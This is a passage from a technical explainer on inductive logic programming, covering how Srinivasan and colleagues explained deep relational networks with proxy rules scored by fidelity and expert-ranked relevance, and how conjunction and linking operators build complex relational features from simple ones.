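| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | does not apply | does not apply |

G1 is 1 exactly when F1 and F2 are both 1, and G2 is 1 exactly when F6 and F7 are both 1. So G1 and G2 are both 1 exactly when all four original features are 1. The two versions therefore cover the same trains in every neighbourhood, so they have the same AgreePos and AgreeNeg, the two counts in the numerator of the fidelity formula.

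The argument depends on G1 having only one definition. If a second clause made G1 also hold for any train with an open car, the structured rule would cover trains that the original rule excludes. Folding clauses also generally requires that a variable for a part, such as Y for a car, not occur elsewhere in the rule if it is hidden inside the new definition. Proxy rules always meet this requirement because X is the only variable in their conditions.

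For the same reason, invented features only regroup what the network's inputs already contain. For example, G1 means "has a short car and a closed car", so it is true of T2, whose short car and closed car are different cars. Inventing G1 does not produce F5, "has a car that is both short and closed".

### When grouping raises relevance

The relevance of a structured explanation is a set of intervals, one for each invented feature in its top clause. The original rule above has the set {[1, 2]}, and the version grouped into G1 and G2 has {[2, 2], [1, 1]}. A set S′ ranks at least as high as a set S if, for every interval in S, some interval in S′ ranks at least as high. Since [2, 2] ranks above [1, 2], the structured version ranks above the original.

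Four conditions can form two groups in seven ways. Three of these raise the relevance because they produce a group with only level-2 conditions: F1 alone, F2 alone, or F1 with F2. The other four leave the relevance unchanged. For example, pairing F1 with F6 and F2 with F7 gives [1, 2] twice.

The ordering ranks the three successful groupings equally, although most readers would probably prefer the one that keeps F1 and F2 together over one that puts F1 by itself and combines F2 with the wheels and the load.

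More strangely, under the same definition, less relevant conditions do not count against an explanation if they form their own group. The rule "F1 and F2" has the set {[2, 2]}, and the structured four-condition rule has {[2, 2], [1, 1]}. Each set ranks at least as high as the other, so the two explanations are equally relevant. An explanation with one highly relevant group ranks high regardless of its other groups.

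Because folding can't change fidelity, the program can work in two stages. It first finds the unstructured rules with the highest fidelity and then looks for groupings of their conditions that raise the relevance. Srinivasan and colleagues considered only divisions into two groups. Their program starts one group with the most relevant condition and keeps adding conditions as long as the group still ranks above the whole rule. Everything left over goes into the other group. (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues took a different approach in 2022, building the structure into the network itself.)

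### The networks in the 2019 experiments

The experiments used seven datasets that ILP researchers had studied for years. The mutagenesis, carcinogenicity and DssTox data describe molecules of varied shapes and sizes by their atoms and bonds. The four Alzheimer's datasets compare drugs that share a template and differ in what is attached to it, so Srinivasan and colleagues call them "quasi-relational".

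These datasets can be small. The description of the *Mutagenesis-Atoms dataset* lists 188 molecules, 125 of them mutagenic and 63 not. The dataset page *Mutagenesis* lists 230 molecules in the full collection. The 188 are the "regression friendly" part, on which linear regression works well, and the other 42 form a separate set.

Each network had three or four hidden layers of 6 to 15 units. An automatic search chose these numbers by comparing the options on part of the training data. During training, dropout switched off randomly chosen units to discourage the network from memorising its examples. This matters because the mutagenesis network, with about 7,100 inputs and 15 units in a layer, had more than 100,000 weights in its first layer but fewer than 190 molecules to learn from.

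Srinivasan and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each dataset into ten parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine. For comparison, they took published results for two ILP methods on the same divisions of the data. One set came from Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan, who had tuned the ILP program's settings through designed experiments, first screening for the settings that affected accuracy and then adjusting those together. Saha and colleagues had reported the other set in 2012. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

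| Dataset | Hidden layers × units | Network | Tuned ILP | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 3 × 15 | 91 | 88 | 85 |
| Carcinogenicity | 3 × 6 | 68 | 58 | 60 |
| DssTox | 4 × 6 | 70 | 73 | 72 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 3 × 12 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| Alzheimer's, choline | 3 × 6 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| Alzheimer's, scop | 4 × 13 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 3 × 14 | 93 | 87 | 84 |

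The network's advantage over each ILP method was statistically significant across the seven datasets (p < 0.05). Comparisons with published figures are less reliable, particularly on the mutagenesis data. According to *Mutagenesis*, accuracies reported on those data may not be directly comparable because researchers have used different amounts of background knowledge. For the study of explanations, the accuracy figures mainly show that the networks the rules imitate are not useless.

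### How closely the rules matched

The table gives the average fidelity of the chosen rules at distance limits of 5 and 10. The last two columns show how many levels the expert's ranking had, and how often adding relevance to fidelity affected the choice of explanation at the limit of 5.

| Dataset | Fidelity, limit 5 | Fidelity, limit 10 | Relevance levels | Choices affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
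| Mutagenesis | 0.99 | 0.96 | 5 | 82% |
| Carcinogenicity | 0.99 | 0.92 | 4 | 77% |
| DssTox | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 0% |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2 | 38% |
| Alzheimer's, choline | 0.89 | 0.83 | 2 | 27% |
| Alzheimer's, scop | 0.89 | 0.86 | 2 | 27% |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2 | 24% |

Rules can have high fidelity to a network that is often wrong. In the carcinogenicity experiment, the network misclassified about a third of the test compounds, yet the rules agreed with its predictions 99% of the time in the smaller neighbourhoods.

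These high figures measure how well the rules fit the same neighbours that the program used to choose them. Cross-validation kept the compound being explained out of the network's training data, but it did not hold back any neighbours to test the rule. Every candidate rule covers the compound itself, so the chosen rule automatically agrees with the network there. A stricter test would choose the rule on some neighbours and score it on others. The highest figures in the table come from only three or five neighbours, which leaves almost none to set aside, so they are the weakest evidence of how a rule would do on a new compound.

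If the network assigns nearly all of a neighbourhood to one class, a rule can also get high fidelity simply by always predicting that class. Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this by reporting the average ratio of positive to negative neighbours, which at limit 5 ranged from 0.21 for DssTox to 0.77 for mutagenesis. They concluded that a rule can't get high fidelity by default.

The averages don't fully support that conclusion. The average would look balanced even if half of the neighbourhoods were entirely positive and the other half entirely negative. In each such neighbourhood, any feature shared by all the compounds would make a perfect one-condition rule, and most active features are shared in this way. The DssTox figure suggests that roughly four neighbours in five were negative, so calling every neighbour negative would agree with about 80% of the predictions, not far below the reported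 87%. The paper doesn't report the fidelity of a rule that covers the whole neighbourhood, which would have been a useful baseline.

The paper has no separate fidelity scores for structured explanations, and none are necessary, because folding preserves fidelity exactly. At limit 5, structured explanations made up 2% of the explanations for carcinogenicity and none of those for the other datasets. At limit 10, they made up 36% for carcinogenicity, 4% for mutagenesis and none for the rest.

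Rule length explains much of this. A rule needs at least three conditions to have a structured explanation, because a two-condition rule can only be split into single conditions, which the definition excludes as trivial. At limit 5, most average rule lengths were one or two conditions. DssTox had longer rules, but all its predicates were at the same level, so grouping could never raise their relevance.

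### How much difference did relevance make?

In the datasets with several levels, King ranked atoms and bonds lowest and more specialised chemical knowledge higher. For carcinogenicity, the levels from lowest to highest were atoms and bonds, functional groups and rings, structural alerts for carcinogens, and the outcomes of genetic tests. For mutagenesis, the five levels were atoms and bonds, distances in three dimensions, functional groups and rings, two chemical properties of the whole molecule, and features that experts had already linked to mutagenicity, although the main text of the 2019 paper gives the number of levels as four. Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan list two expert-identified structural properties for this dataset, the presence of three or more benzene rings and membership of a class of compounds called acenthrylenes.

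Srinivasan and colleagues conjectured that relevance affects the choice more often when the ranking has more levels. The results are consistent with this. On average, relevance affected the choice 80% of the time for mutagenesis and carcinogenicity, 29% for the four Alzheimer's datasets, which have two levels, and 0% for DssTox, which has one. The DssTox result was certain in advance, because relevance can't separate one rule from another when the ranking has only one level. The number of levels may not explain the whole difference among the other datasets, because mutagenesis and carcinogenicity also had the fewest neighbours and the most inputs, both of which produce more ties for relevance to break.

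Because so few explanations at limit 5 were structured, choosing by relevance there must mostly have replaced one unstructured rule with another. The choice was also limited to the top five rules, at most, that the beam search returned for each compound, while the number of tied rules could be extremely large. A more relevant rule with the same fidelity may often have existed outside that set.

The percentages record changes, which may not be improvements. An arbitrary ranking of the predicates would also have changed many choices where rules tied. In the 2003 experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the expert's order with a random one and showed that the expert's knowledge helped the search, but the 2019 experiments included no such comparison.

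### One explanation in detail

The 2019 paper prints the explanations for the carcinogenicity compound with 397 active features. Its network had 2,196 inputs, well below the average for that dataset, and correctly predicted the positive class. The unstructured rule had five conditions and matched the network on the whole neighbourhood:

| Condition | Meaning | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| F537 | has a hydrogen atom of type 3 with a charge of at least 0.115 | [1, 1] |
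| F1196 | has a carbon atom of type 22 with a charge of at least −0.111, and a carbon atom of type 22 with the same charge | [1, 1] |
| F610 | has a non-aromatic six-membered ring containing an atom other than carbon, and a positive Ames test | [2, 4] |
| F611 | has a negative Salmonella test and a positive mouse lymphoma test | [4, 4] |
| F1657 | has a positive mouse lymphoma test, one negative test for chromosome damage and one positive test for exchanges between chromatids | [4, 4] |

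This rule is far easier to take in than 2,196 inputs and their weights, but still not easy to understand. The second half of F1196 adds nothing, since both halves can refer to the same atom. The mouse lymphoma test appears twice. The rule also requires a positive Ames test and a negative Salmonella test, although the Ames test uses Salmonella bacteria. The two results may come from separate entries in the data, but a reader can't tell from the rule.

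Three different groupings raised the relevance from {[1, 4]} to {[1, 4], [4, 4]}. The first sets F1657 apart, the second sets F611 apart, and the third puts F611 and F1657 together. As in the trains example, the ordering ranks all three equally. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the result as gathering the test outcomes into one group, but only the third grouping does so for both F611 and F1657, and it still leaves the positive Ames result in F610. The main text shows the first grouping, which leaves F611 among the atoms.

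### Did anyone test the explanations with people?

Srinivasan and colleagues did not run a user study. They report that the domain expert correctly identified the class of this one compound when they showed him the rule. With two classes, a guess would be right about half the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the rule helped him. They state that using an expert's preferences doesn't guarantee that the expert will understand the explanations, and they left comprehensibility outside the scope of the paper. They proposed that a domain expert next rate structured and unstructured explanations side by side.

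They also suggested, but did not test, uses outside chemistry. In a recommender system, a film's director might rank above its other attributes for a particular genre. For predicting what a gene does, relations based on laboratory evidence might rank above those based on computation.

### Are the preferred rules the network's reasons?

The experiments didn't test whether the network relied on the conditions in the chosen rules. Fidelity only compares a rule's predictions with the network's, and the relevance levels come from an expert's beliefs about chemistry, which may not match what the network uses. Preferring relevant conditions could sometimes even favor a rule that is further from how the network makes its predictions.

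A network might predict East exactly when a train has a three-wheeled car (F6) and give its other inputs zero weight. If every neighbour with a three-wheeled car also has a short car (F1), and the remaining neighbours have neither, the rules "F1" and "F6" both have fidelity 1. The expert ranks length as more relevant than wheels, so the program returns "F1", a feature that the network doesn't use. Even if the expert is right that short cars matter in eastbound trains, the explanation omits this network's dependence on wheels, which is what someone checking the network most needs to know.

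A train with a short car and no three-wheeled car would expose the mistake, because the network would predict West and the rule would predict East. Srinivasan and colleagues accepted that causal explanations need tests like this, in which the program changes something about the instance and checks the new prediction. They hoped that relevance might help indirectly, since conditions with no causal role should have low relevance. That reasoning applies to causes in the world, such as what makes a compound carcinogenic, and not to causes of the network's output. They also noted that such tests were hard to use in practice because nobody knew how well deep relational machines would perform on inputs very different from their training data.

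## What operations build complex relational features from simple ones?

To combine "has a short car" and "has a closed car" into "has a car that is both short and closed", a program has to operate on the feature definitions, where the cars appear as variables. Folding cannot do this because it only regroups the conditions of a proxy rule. In 2022, Srinivasan and colleagues identified two operators that can. The conjunction operator (ρ2) joins two feature definitions, and the linking operator (ρ1) makes two variables stand for the same part, such as a car. Given enough "simple" definitions, the two operators can build an equivalent of every feature definition that a chosen logical language allows.

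### Modes: which clauses the language allows

The language comes from mode declarations, which state how each predicate may appear in a clause. For the trains, they could be:

```
modeh( p(+train) )
modeb( has_car(+train, -car) )
modeb( short(+car) )       modeb( long(+car) )
modeb( closed(+car) )      modeb( open(+car) )
modeb( +car = +car )
```

`modeh` describes the head of the clause and `modeb` describes a condition in the body. A plus sign marks an input, a variable that must already have a value when the program, working from left to right, reaches the condition. A minus sign marks an output, a variable that the condition gives a value. So `has_car` takes a train and supplies a car, while `short` takes a car and checks whether it is short. The word after the sign is the variable's type. In a family example from *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*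 (2021), `+person` marks an input that must be a person.

A third sign, #, marks a place for a constant. With the mode `wheels(+car, #number)`, a clause can contain `wheels(Y, 3)`, which lets a program express "has a car with three wheels".

These declarations rule out `p(X) ← short(Y)`, because nothing supplies the car Y, and `p(X) ← short(X)`, because X is a train and `short` takes a car. They allow `p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y)`, because the head supplies X, `has_car` takes X and supplies Y, and `short` takes Y.

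The survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) calls modes the most popular way to restrict the rules that an ILP system may consider. In Progol and Aleph, modes distinguish inputs from outputs because these systems learn Prolog programs, where the order of conditions matters. ILASP doesn't need this distinction because it learns programs in a language where the order doesn't matter.

The theory of the two operators relies on three properties of the modes. First, each predicate has only one mode, which determines which of its variables are inputs. If a program also needed to go from a car to its train, the background knowledge could define a second predicate, such as `car_of(+car, -train)`. Second, every condition in a body has at least one input, so every condition is connected to the object that the clause describes. Third, the language allows equalities between two inputs of the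 same type, because the linking operator adds them.

### The dependency graph

Some conditions depend on others for their inputs. In "has a short car", the program can't check `short(Y)` until `has_car(X, Y)` has supplied a car. A dependency graph has an arrow from the head to each condition that takes X as an input, and from one condition to a later one if the first outputs a variable that the later one takes as an input.

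Here is the graph for "has a short car and has a closed car":

```
        ┌──> has_car(X, Y) ──> short(Y)
p(X) ───┤
        └──> has_car(X, Z) ──> closed(Z)
```

The head has two outgoing arrows, one to each `has_car` condition. The first `has_car` supplies Y to `short`, and the second supplies Z to `closed`. No arrow leaves `short(Y)` or `closed(Z)`, so these are the final conditions, or sinks.

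The graph for "has a car that is both short and closed" divides one step later:

```
                          ┌──> short(Y)
p(X) ──> has_car(X, Y) ───┤
                          └──> closed(Y)
```

This graph also has two final conditions, but both take the car that a single `has_car` condition supplies.

A simple feature is one whose definition has exactly one final condition. The paper calls such a feature "M-simple", where M is the set of modes. The term includes M because the same predicates with different modes would give different graphs. The examples below use three more predicates: `longer(+car, +car)` compares two cars, `carries(+car, -load)` supplies a car's load, and `triangular(+load)` checks the load's shape.

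| Feature | Body of the definition | Final conditions | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a car | `has_car(X, Y)` | `has_car(X, Y)` | yes |
| has a short car | `has_car(X, Y), short(Y)` | `short(Y)` | yes |
| has a car with a triangular load | `has_car(X, Y), carries(Y, L), triangular(L)` | `triangular(L)` | yes |
| has a car that is longer than another | `has_car(X, Y), has_car(X, Z), longer(Y, Z)` | `longer(Y, Z)` | yes |
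| has a short car and has a closed car | `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)` | `short(Y)`, `closed(Z)` | no |
| has a car that is both short and closed | `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)` | `short(Y)`, `closed(Y)` | no |

A simple feature can therefore have several conditions and mention several parts, as long as all the earlier conditions lead to the final one. The feature about two cars of different lengths is simple because both `has_car` conditions supply cars for the same comparison.

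The background knowledge also affects which features are simple. If it included a predicate `short_closed(+car)`, a program could define "has a car that is both short and closed" with one final condition. Even with fixed predicates, a simple definition and a non-simple one can cover the same trains. For example, adding a second, unused `has_car(X, Z)` to "has a short car" adds a final condition but doesn't change which trains the definition covers.

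### The basis of a feature

Any feature definition can be broken down into simple ones. Each simple feature keeps one final condition and everything that leads to it, and omits the rest of the body. Together, the simple features for all the final conditions form the original feature's basis.

For "has a car that is both short and closed", starting from `short(Y)` and then from `closed(Y)` gives:

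```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y)
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), closed(Y)
```

The `has_car` condition appears in both because both final conditions depend on it.

By the Basis Lemma of Srinivasan and colleagues, whenever a clause in the mode language has k final conditions, its basis consists of k simple clauses from the same language, which together contain every condition of the original.

Each clause in the basis keeps all the conditions that supply its inputs, directly or through other conditions, so it still obeys the modes. It has only one final condition, because every other condition in it has an arrow in the graph leading towards that one. Every condition in the original clause also appears in the basis. Because the clause is finite and the arrows never run backwards, following them forward from any condition eventually leads to a final condition, and the starting condition belongs to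 the basis clause for that final condition.

However, the basis loses some information. "Has a short car and has a closed car" and "has a car that is both short and closed" have the same basis, apart from the names of the variables. The two simple features don't record whether the short car and the closed car were originally the same car, so rebuilding the second feature requires restoring that information.

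### Joining and linking

The conjunction operator takes two feature definitions with no variable in common except X:

C₁: p(X) ← B₁(X, Y₁, ..., Yₘ)

C₂: p(X) ← B₂(X, Z₁, ..., Zₙ)

Here B₁ and B₂ stand for the two lists of conditions, and the Y's and Z's are the variables for parts. The operator puts both lists into one body:

ρ2(C₁, C₂): p(X) ← B₁(X, Y₁, ..., Yₘ), B₂(X, Z₁, ..., Zₙ)

If the original definitions use the same variable name for a part, the program renames one of the variables before joining the definitions. Otherwise, joining "has a car Y that is short" to "has a car Y that is closed" would require a single car to be both short and closed.

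Because the lists share only X, the program can search for the parts in B₁ separately from those in B₂. The new feature is true of an object x exactly when both old features are, so its value is f₁(x) × f₂(x), where f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the old features' values, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

The linking operator takes one feature definition and two of its part-variables, which must have the same type:

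C: p(X) ← B(X, Y₁, ..., Yₙ)

ρ1(C): p(X) ← B(X, Y₁, ..., Yₙ), Yᵢ = Yⱼ

One definition can give several results, depending on the choice of Yᵢ and Yⱼ. A definition with four car-variables has six pairs to choose from. A car-variable can't be linked to a load-variable, because no object is both a car and a load.

Linking adds an equality to a feature's conditions, so it can only make the feature stricter. Some links make a feature too strict to be useful. For example, linking the cars in "has a short car and has a long car" gives "has a car that is both short and long", which is never true.

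In the abstract of the paper's journal version (*Machine Learning*, 2024), Srinivasan and colleagues present features as functions and the operators as ways of composing them. A program can compute the value of a joined feature from just the values of the two features it combines, but for a linked feature it generally has to return to the facts about the parts, which a network that receives only zeros and ones cannot do.

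### A derivation in four steps

"Has a car that is both short and closed" takes two simple features and one use of each operator.

1. Start with the simple feature "has a short car":

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y)
```

2. Take a second simple feature, "has a closed car", with a different name for the car:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)
```

3. Join them with ρ2:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)
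```

4. Link Y and Z with ρ1:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z), Y = Z
```

Since Y and Z now name the same car, replacing Z with Y changes nothing. The equality becomes Y = Y, which is always true, and `has_car(X, Y)` occurs twice. Deleting the equality and the repetition leaves the familiar definition:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
```

This tidying is not a third operator. The clause from step 4 and the shorter one are true of exactly the same trains.

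Both example trains, T1 and T2, satisfy the clause from step 3. Only T1 satisfies the clause from step 4, which requires Y = Z, because T2's short car and closed car are different cars.

A feature with more parts may need several links. Suppose the background knowledge also says which loads are heavy, and take "has a closed car with a load that is both triangular and heavy":

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), closed(Y),
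       carries(Y, L), triangular(L), heavy(L)
```

The final conditions are `closed(Y)`, `triangular(L)` and `heavy(L)`, so the basis has three simple features. The first mentions a car, and the other two mention a car and its load. Joining all three takes two uses of ρ2 and leaves three car-variables and two load-variables. Three links then bring the copies back together:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y1), closed(Y1),
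       has_car(X, Y2), carries(Y2, L2), triangular(L2),
       has_car(X, Y3), carries(Y3, L3), heavy(L3),
       Y1 = Y2, Y2 = Y3, L2 = L3
```

In general, building a feature from the k simple features in its basis takes k − 1 joins. Each part-variable that occurs in m of these simple features then takes m − 1 links, so a variable that occurs in only one needs none.

### What "complete" means

The Derivation Lemma generalizes this recipe to any clause C in the mode language. Given any set of simple features that includes C's basis, ρ1 and ρ2 can derive a clause equivalent to C.

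The derivation gives each simple feature its own variables, joins the features with ρ2, and uses ρ1 to equate the copies of each original variable. The result, C′, is equivalent to C. If C is true of an object because of certain parts, using the same part for every copy of a variable satisfies all the conditions of C′, including the equalities. Conversely, if C′ is true of the object, the equalities force the copies of each variable to stand for one part, and those parts satisfy C because the Basis Lemma guarantees that no condition is missing.

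The abstract of the 2024 version describes the result as the ability to derive "all possible complex features". More precisely, every clause of the mode language has an equivalent that ρ1 and ρ2 can derive from a sufficient set of simple features. A set is sufficient for a clause if it includes the clause's basis. It is sufficient for the whole language if it includes the basis of every clause, or if an equivalent of every basis can be derived from it.

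For example, the modes at the start of the section allow only five simple features, apart from rewordings with the same meaning: "has a car", "has a short car", "has a long car", "has a closed car" and "has an open car". If every car is either short or long and either closed or open, how many different features can these five produce, excluding contradictory ones such as "has a car that is both short and long"?

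A feature can mention i of the two lengths and j of the two roof types, each of which some car must have. That gives i × j combinations of a length with a roof type, and the feature may or may not require each combination to occur on a single car. So there are 2^(i×j) possibilities for each choice of lengths and roof types. Adding them up for all choices, with i and j each running from 0 to 2, gives

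Σ C(2, i) × C(2, j) × 2^(i×j) = 4 + 18 + 25 = 47

where C(2, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from two. The terms 4, 18 and 25 are the totals for i = 0, 1 and 2. The operators can derive all 47 features from the five simple ones, and 31 of them need at least one link.

Completeness is relative to the modes. These clauses can't contain "not" or "or", so no derivation gives "has no closed car". They also can't express "has at least two short cars", because two variables may stand for the same car and no predicate in the modes requires them to differ. Adding a predicate `different(+car, +car)` would make that feature expressible. The basis would then include a new simple feature, "has two different cars", which can't be built from the five above.

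A sufficient set for a whole language can also be infinite. With a mode such as `coupled(+car, -car)`, which goes from a car to the next one, the definitions can follow a train for any number of cars:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), coupled(Y, Z)
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), coupled(Y, Z), coupled(Z, W)
```

Both of these features are simple because each has a single final condition, and neither can be built from shorter simple features. A depth limit, like the one used for drawing features at random, limits the length of such chains. The Derivation Lemma needs only the basis of one clause at a time, and that basis is always finite.

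The lemma guarantees that a derivation exists, but a program can't use it to decide which possible features are worth deriving. For example, a definition containing ten simple features about cars has 45 pairs of car-variables to link, before counting combinations of links.

### Building a feature one step at a time

A derivation can have branches. For "has a short closed car and a long open car", a program could build the short closed car on one branch and the long open car on another, then join the two:

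1. Join "has a short car" to "has a closed car", and link the cars.
2. Join "has a long car" to "has an open car", and link the cars.
3. Join the two results.

In a linear derivation, the program works on only one clause. At each step, it either links two variables in that clause or joins one more simple feature to it. The same feature then takes five steps after the initial "has a short car": join "has a closed car", link, join "has a long car", join "has an open car", link.

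By the Linear Derivation Lemma, branches are never necessary. If ρ1 and ρ2 can derive a clause from a set of simple features, a linear derivation from the same set gives an equivalent clause.

This is because the program can do the joins in any order and add the links afterwards. Every branch starts from simple features, so the program can join all of those one after another, including a simple feature twice if two branches used it. The joins keep every part-variable, so the program can then add all the equalities that the branches would have added. The finished clause has the same conditions and equalities, although possibly in another order.

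This allows a program to search by extending a single clause, as ILP programs normally do, but each join adds a whole simple feature. Adding conditions one at a time would involve intermediate steps such as `has_car(X, Z)`, which introduces a car without yet specifying any of its properties.

In this example, both versions use three joins and two links, but the branching version can do some of them in parallel. It therefore needs three stages (two joins, then two links, then a final join), while the linear version needs five. This matters if each stage is a layer of a neural network, which is how Srinivasan and colleagues use the operators.

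### When joining alone is enough

The idea of simple clauses came from LIME, an earlier ILP program unrelated to the later explanation method of the same name. McCreath and Sharma (1998), in *LIME*, describe simple clauses as parts of a clause that are effectively independent in the variables they use. The program combines simple clauses into candidate rules instead of growing a rule one condition at a time. According to the thesis abstract on *Eric McCreath's Home Page*, this is meant to control the explosion in the number of rules the program would otherwise have to search.

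The earlier result about what such combinations can express applies to determinate relations, in which each input has exactly one output. The mode `first_car(+train, -car)` would normally describe one, because a train has only one first car, but `has_car` is not determinate, because a train can have many.

For determinate relations, joining is enough. Here is the result of joining "the first car is short" to "the first car is closed":

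```
p(X) ← first_car(X, Y), short(Y), first_car(X, Z), closed(Z)
```

Y and Z are different variables, but both must refer to the first car of X. The clause therefore already means "the first car is both short and closed", and adding Y = Z would not change its meaning. Likewise, if each car carries exactly one load, two variables for the load of the first car must be equal. Each determinate relation maps equal inputs to equal outputs, so all the copies that a join creates stay equal.

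In the earlier example with three simple features, replacing `has_car` with `first_car` and making `carries` determinate would make all three links unnecessary, so two joins would be enough.

Determinacy only guarantees agreement between copies of the same variable. It doesn't make the first car of a train its last car. A feature that requires this, "the first car is also the last", needs an equality of its own:

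```
p(X) ← first_car(X, Y), last_car(X, Z), Y = Z
```

Equality takes two inputs, so this clause has only one final condition, `Y = Z`. The clause is already a simple feature that a program can start from, so the result for determinate relations still holds.

Early work on turning relations into fixed-length inputs often allowed only determinate relations. LINUS allowed no variables in a rule's body beyond those in its head, and its successor DINUS allowed extra variables only if they were determinate. Lavrač and Flach (2001), in *An Extended Transformation Approach to Inductive Logic Programming*, relaxed this restriction by first constructing features with nondeterminate variables and then giving them to LINUS. They illustrated the approach with the trains problem and the mutagenesis data.

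A train can have several cars, a molecule several atoms, and an atom several bonds, so two variables can satisfy identical conditions and still stand for different parts. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped the assumption of determinacy, and ρ1 supplies the equalities that this assumption used to guarantee.

### Where simple features sit among other kinds

ILP researchers have also classified features by how closely their conditions are connected. *What Kinds of Relational Features Are Useful for Statistical Learning?* (Saha, Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan, 2013) compares five sets of features, some of which contain others. The largest, Fd, contains every feature that a definite clause can define within the restrictions of the domain, such as its modes. The smallest, Fe, contains "elementary" features, which must meet substantial extra restrictions.

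Two of the sets in between bear directly on ρ1 and ρ2. Fi contains the connected features, whose conditions can't be split into groups that share no part-variable. Fs contains the simple features. Applied to the small language of trains, the definitions give:

| Set | Features it contains | Number for the trains | Example that the next set excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fd | all that the modes allow | 47 | has a short car and has a closed car |
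| Fi | connected features | 9 | has a car that is both short and closed |
| Fs | simple features | 5 | |

"Has a short car and has a closed car" is not connected, because one pair of conditions mentions only Y and the other only Z. "Has a car that is both short and closed" is connected through Y, but it has two final conditions, so it isn't simple.

Every simple feature is connected. Each condition in its body except the final one has an arrow to another condition, meaning it supplies a part-variable that the other takes. The arrows from every condition lead to the same final condition, which links the whole body.

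*Learning Discriminative Relational Features for Sequence Labeling* (2017) has a related classification. It calls a clause "minimal" if it can't be built from smaller clauses that share no part-variable, which is close to "connected". Its "absolute features" must be minimal, and each new variable must also be used in some condition, either directly or through other variables. "Has a car" counts as a simple feature here, but it would fail the second requirement because it has no condition on the car.

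Starting from connected features makes ρ1 unnecessary, because the conditions of any feature fall into connected groups that share only X, and ρ2 can join those groups. However, this can require many more starting features. If cars have ten yes-or-no properties that can occur in any combination, there are 11 simple features ("has a car" and one for each property) but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 connected features, one for each set of properties that a single car might have to satisfy.

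A predictor may not need the largest set of features. On datasets from the ILP literature, Saha and colleagues found that ordinary statistical learners with smaller sets of features could match the best results at the time. They suggest that a statistical learner may capture some complex structure by combining simpler features. But they compared how well the models predict, and a model can predict well from features that merely tend to occur alongside the relation a chemist has in mind.

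## Why can some features not be expressed unless they are supplied as inputs?

A model can predict well from features that only occur alongside a relation, but a proxy rule that explains a prediction by that relation must express the relation itself. In 2022, Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the proxy rules in their 2019 paper "effectively only perform" ρ2, the operation that joins two feature definitions. The rules do not perform ρ1, which makes two part-variables stand for the same part. They are therefore incomplete, because the logical language contains features that no proxy rule over the supplied features can express.

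### Why a rule can't link parts

In an example from their 2018 preprint, Srinivasan and colleagues write out the quantifiers that most feature definitions leave unstated. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the definition of "has a short car" is:

```
∀X ( F1(X) ← ∃Y ( has_car(X, Y), short(Y) ) )
```

The Y introduced by ∃Y has meaning only inside the brackets that follow it. The definition of F2, "has a closed car", has its own ∃Y and would mean the same with Z in place of Y.

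The preprint also requires every condition of a proxy rule to have the form Fi(X), so X is the only variable that the conditions can share. Take the rule `Class(X, East) ← F1(X), F2(X)`. Replacing each condition with its definition, and giving the two cars different names, turns it into:

```
Class(X, East) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y),
                 has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)
```

ρ2 produces this body from F1 and F2. In the same way, a proxy rule with n conditions corresponds to n − 1 uses of ρ2. To require a car that is both short and closed, the rule would also need the condition Y = Z, which can't be added because neither variable occurs in the rule as written.

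In general, for any two conditions A and B on an object's parts,

∃y ( A(x, y) ∧ B(x, y) ) implies ∃y A(x, y) ∧ ∃z B(x, z)

where ∧ means "and". The implication doesn't run the other way. If one part meets both conditions, then some part meets A and some part meets B, but two different parts, like the short car and the closed car of T2, can also make the right-hand side true. A rule that joins features where it should have linked them is therefore always too general. It covers every object that it should, and possibly others.

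The same difference matters in chemistry. Suppose a network's inputs include "has a benzene ring with a chlorine atom attached" and "has a benzene ring with a nitro group attached". A rule that combines these two inputs can't require the chlorine and the nitro group to be on the same ring, so it also covers a molecule made of two joined benzene rings with the chlorine on one and the nitro group on the other.

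The rule that Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2019 for a compound in the carcinogenicity data has this limitation. It requires a hydrogen atom of a certain type and charge (F537) and a carbon atom of another type (F1196), but it can't require that the hydrogen be bonded to that carbon, because each atom is named only within its own feature definition. The laboratory tests in the same rule don't have this problem, since their results describe the whole compound.

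### A proof with two trains

The trains T1 and T2 prove that the gap exists. T1 has a short closed car and a long open car, while T2 has a short open car and a long closed car. Suppose the supplied features are F1 to F4: "has a short car", "has a closed car", "has a long car" and "has an open car".

A proxy rule uses some non-empty subset of these four features, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules. All four features are true of both trains, so all 15 rules cover both trains. But F5, "has a car that is both short and closed", is true of T1 and false of T2, so none of the 15 rules can be equivalent to it. Supplying "has a car" as a fifth feature does not help, since both trains have cars.

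These five inputs are all the simple features of the small trains language. Joining them gives only 16 of the language's 47 features, one for each choice of lengths and roof types that the train must have somewhere.

A feature's length has little to do with whether a rule can express it. A rule with four conditions expresses "has a short car, a long car, a closed car and an open car", but no rule over these inputs expresses F5, which mentions only one car.

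### The mistake in the 2019 trains example

The 2019 paper introduces relational features with an example that overlooks this gap. Srinivasan and colleagues begin with a clause for classifying eastbound trains:

```
Class(X, East) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
```

They obtain two features from it, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", and state that the clause could now be written with those two features as its conditions:

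```
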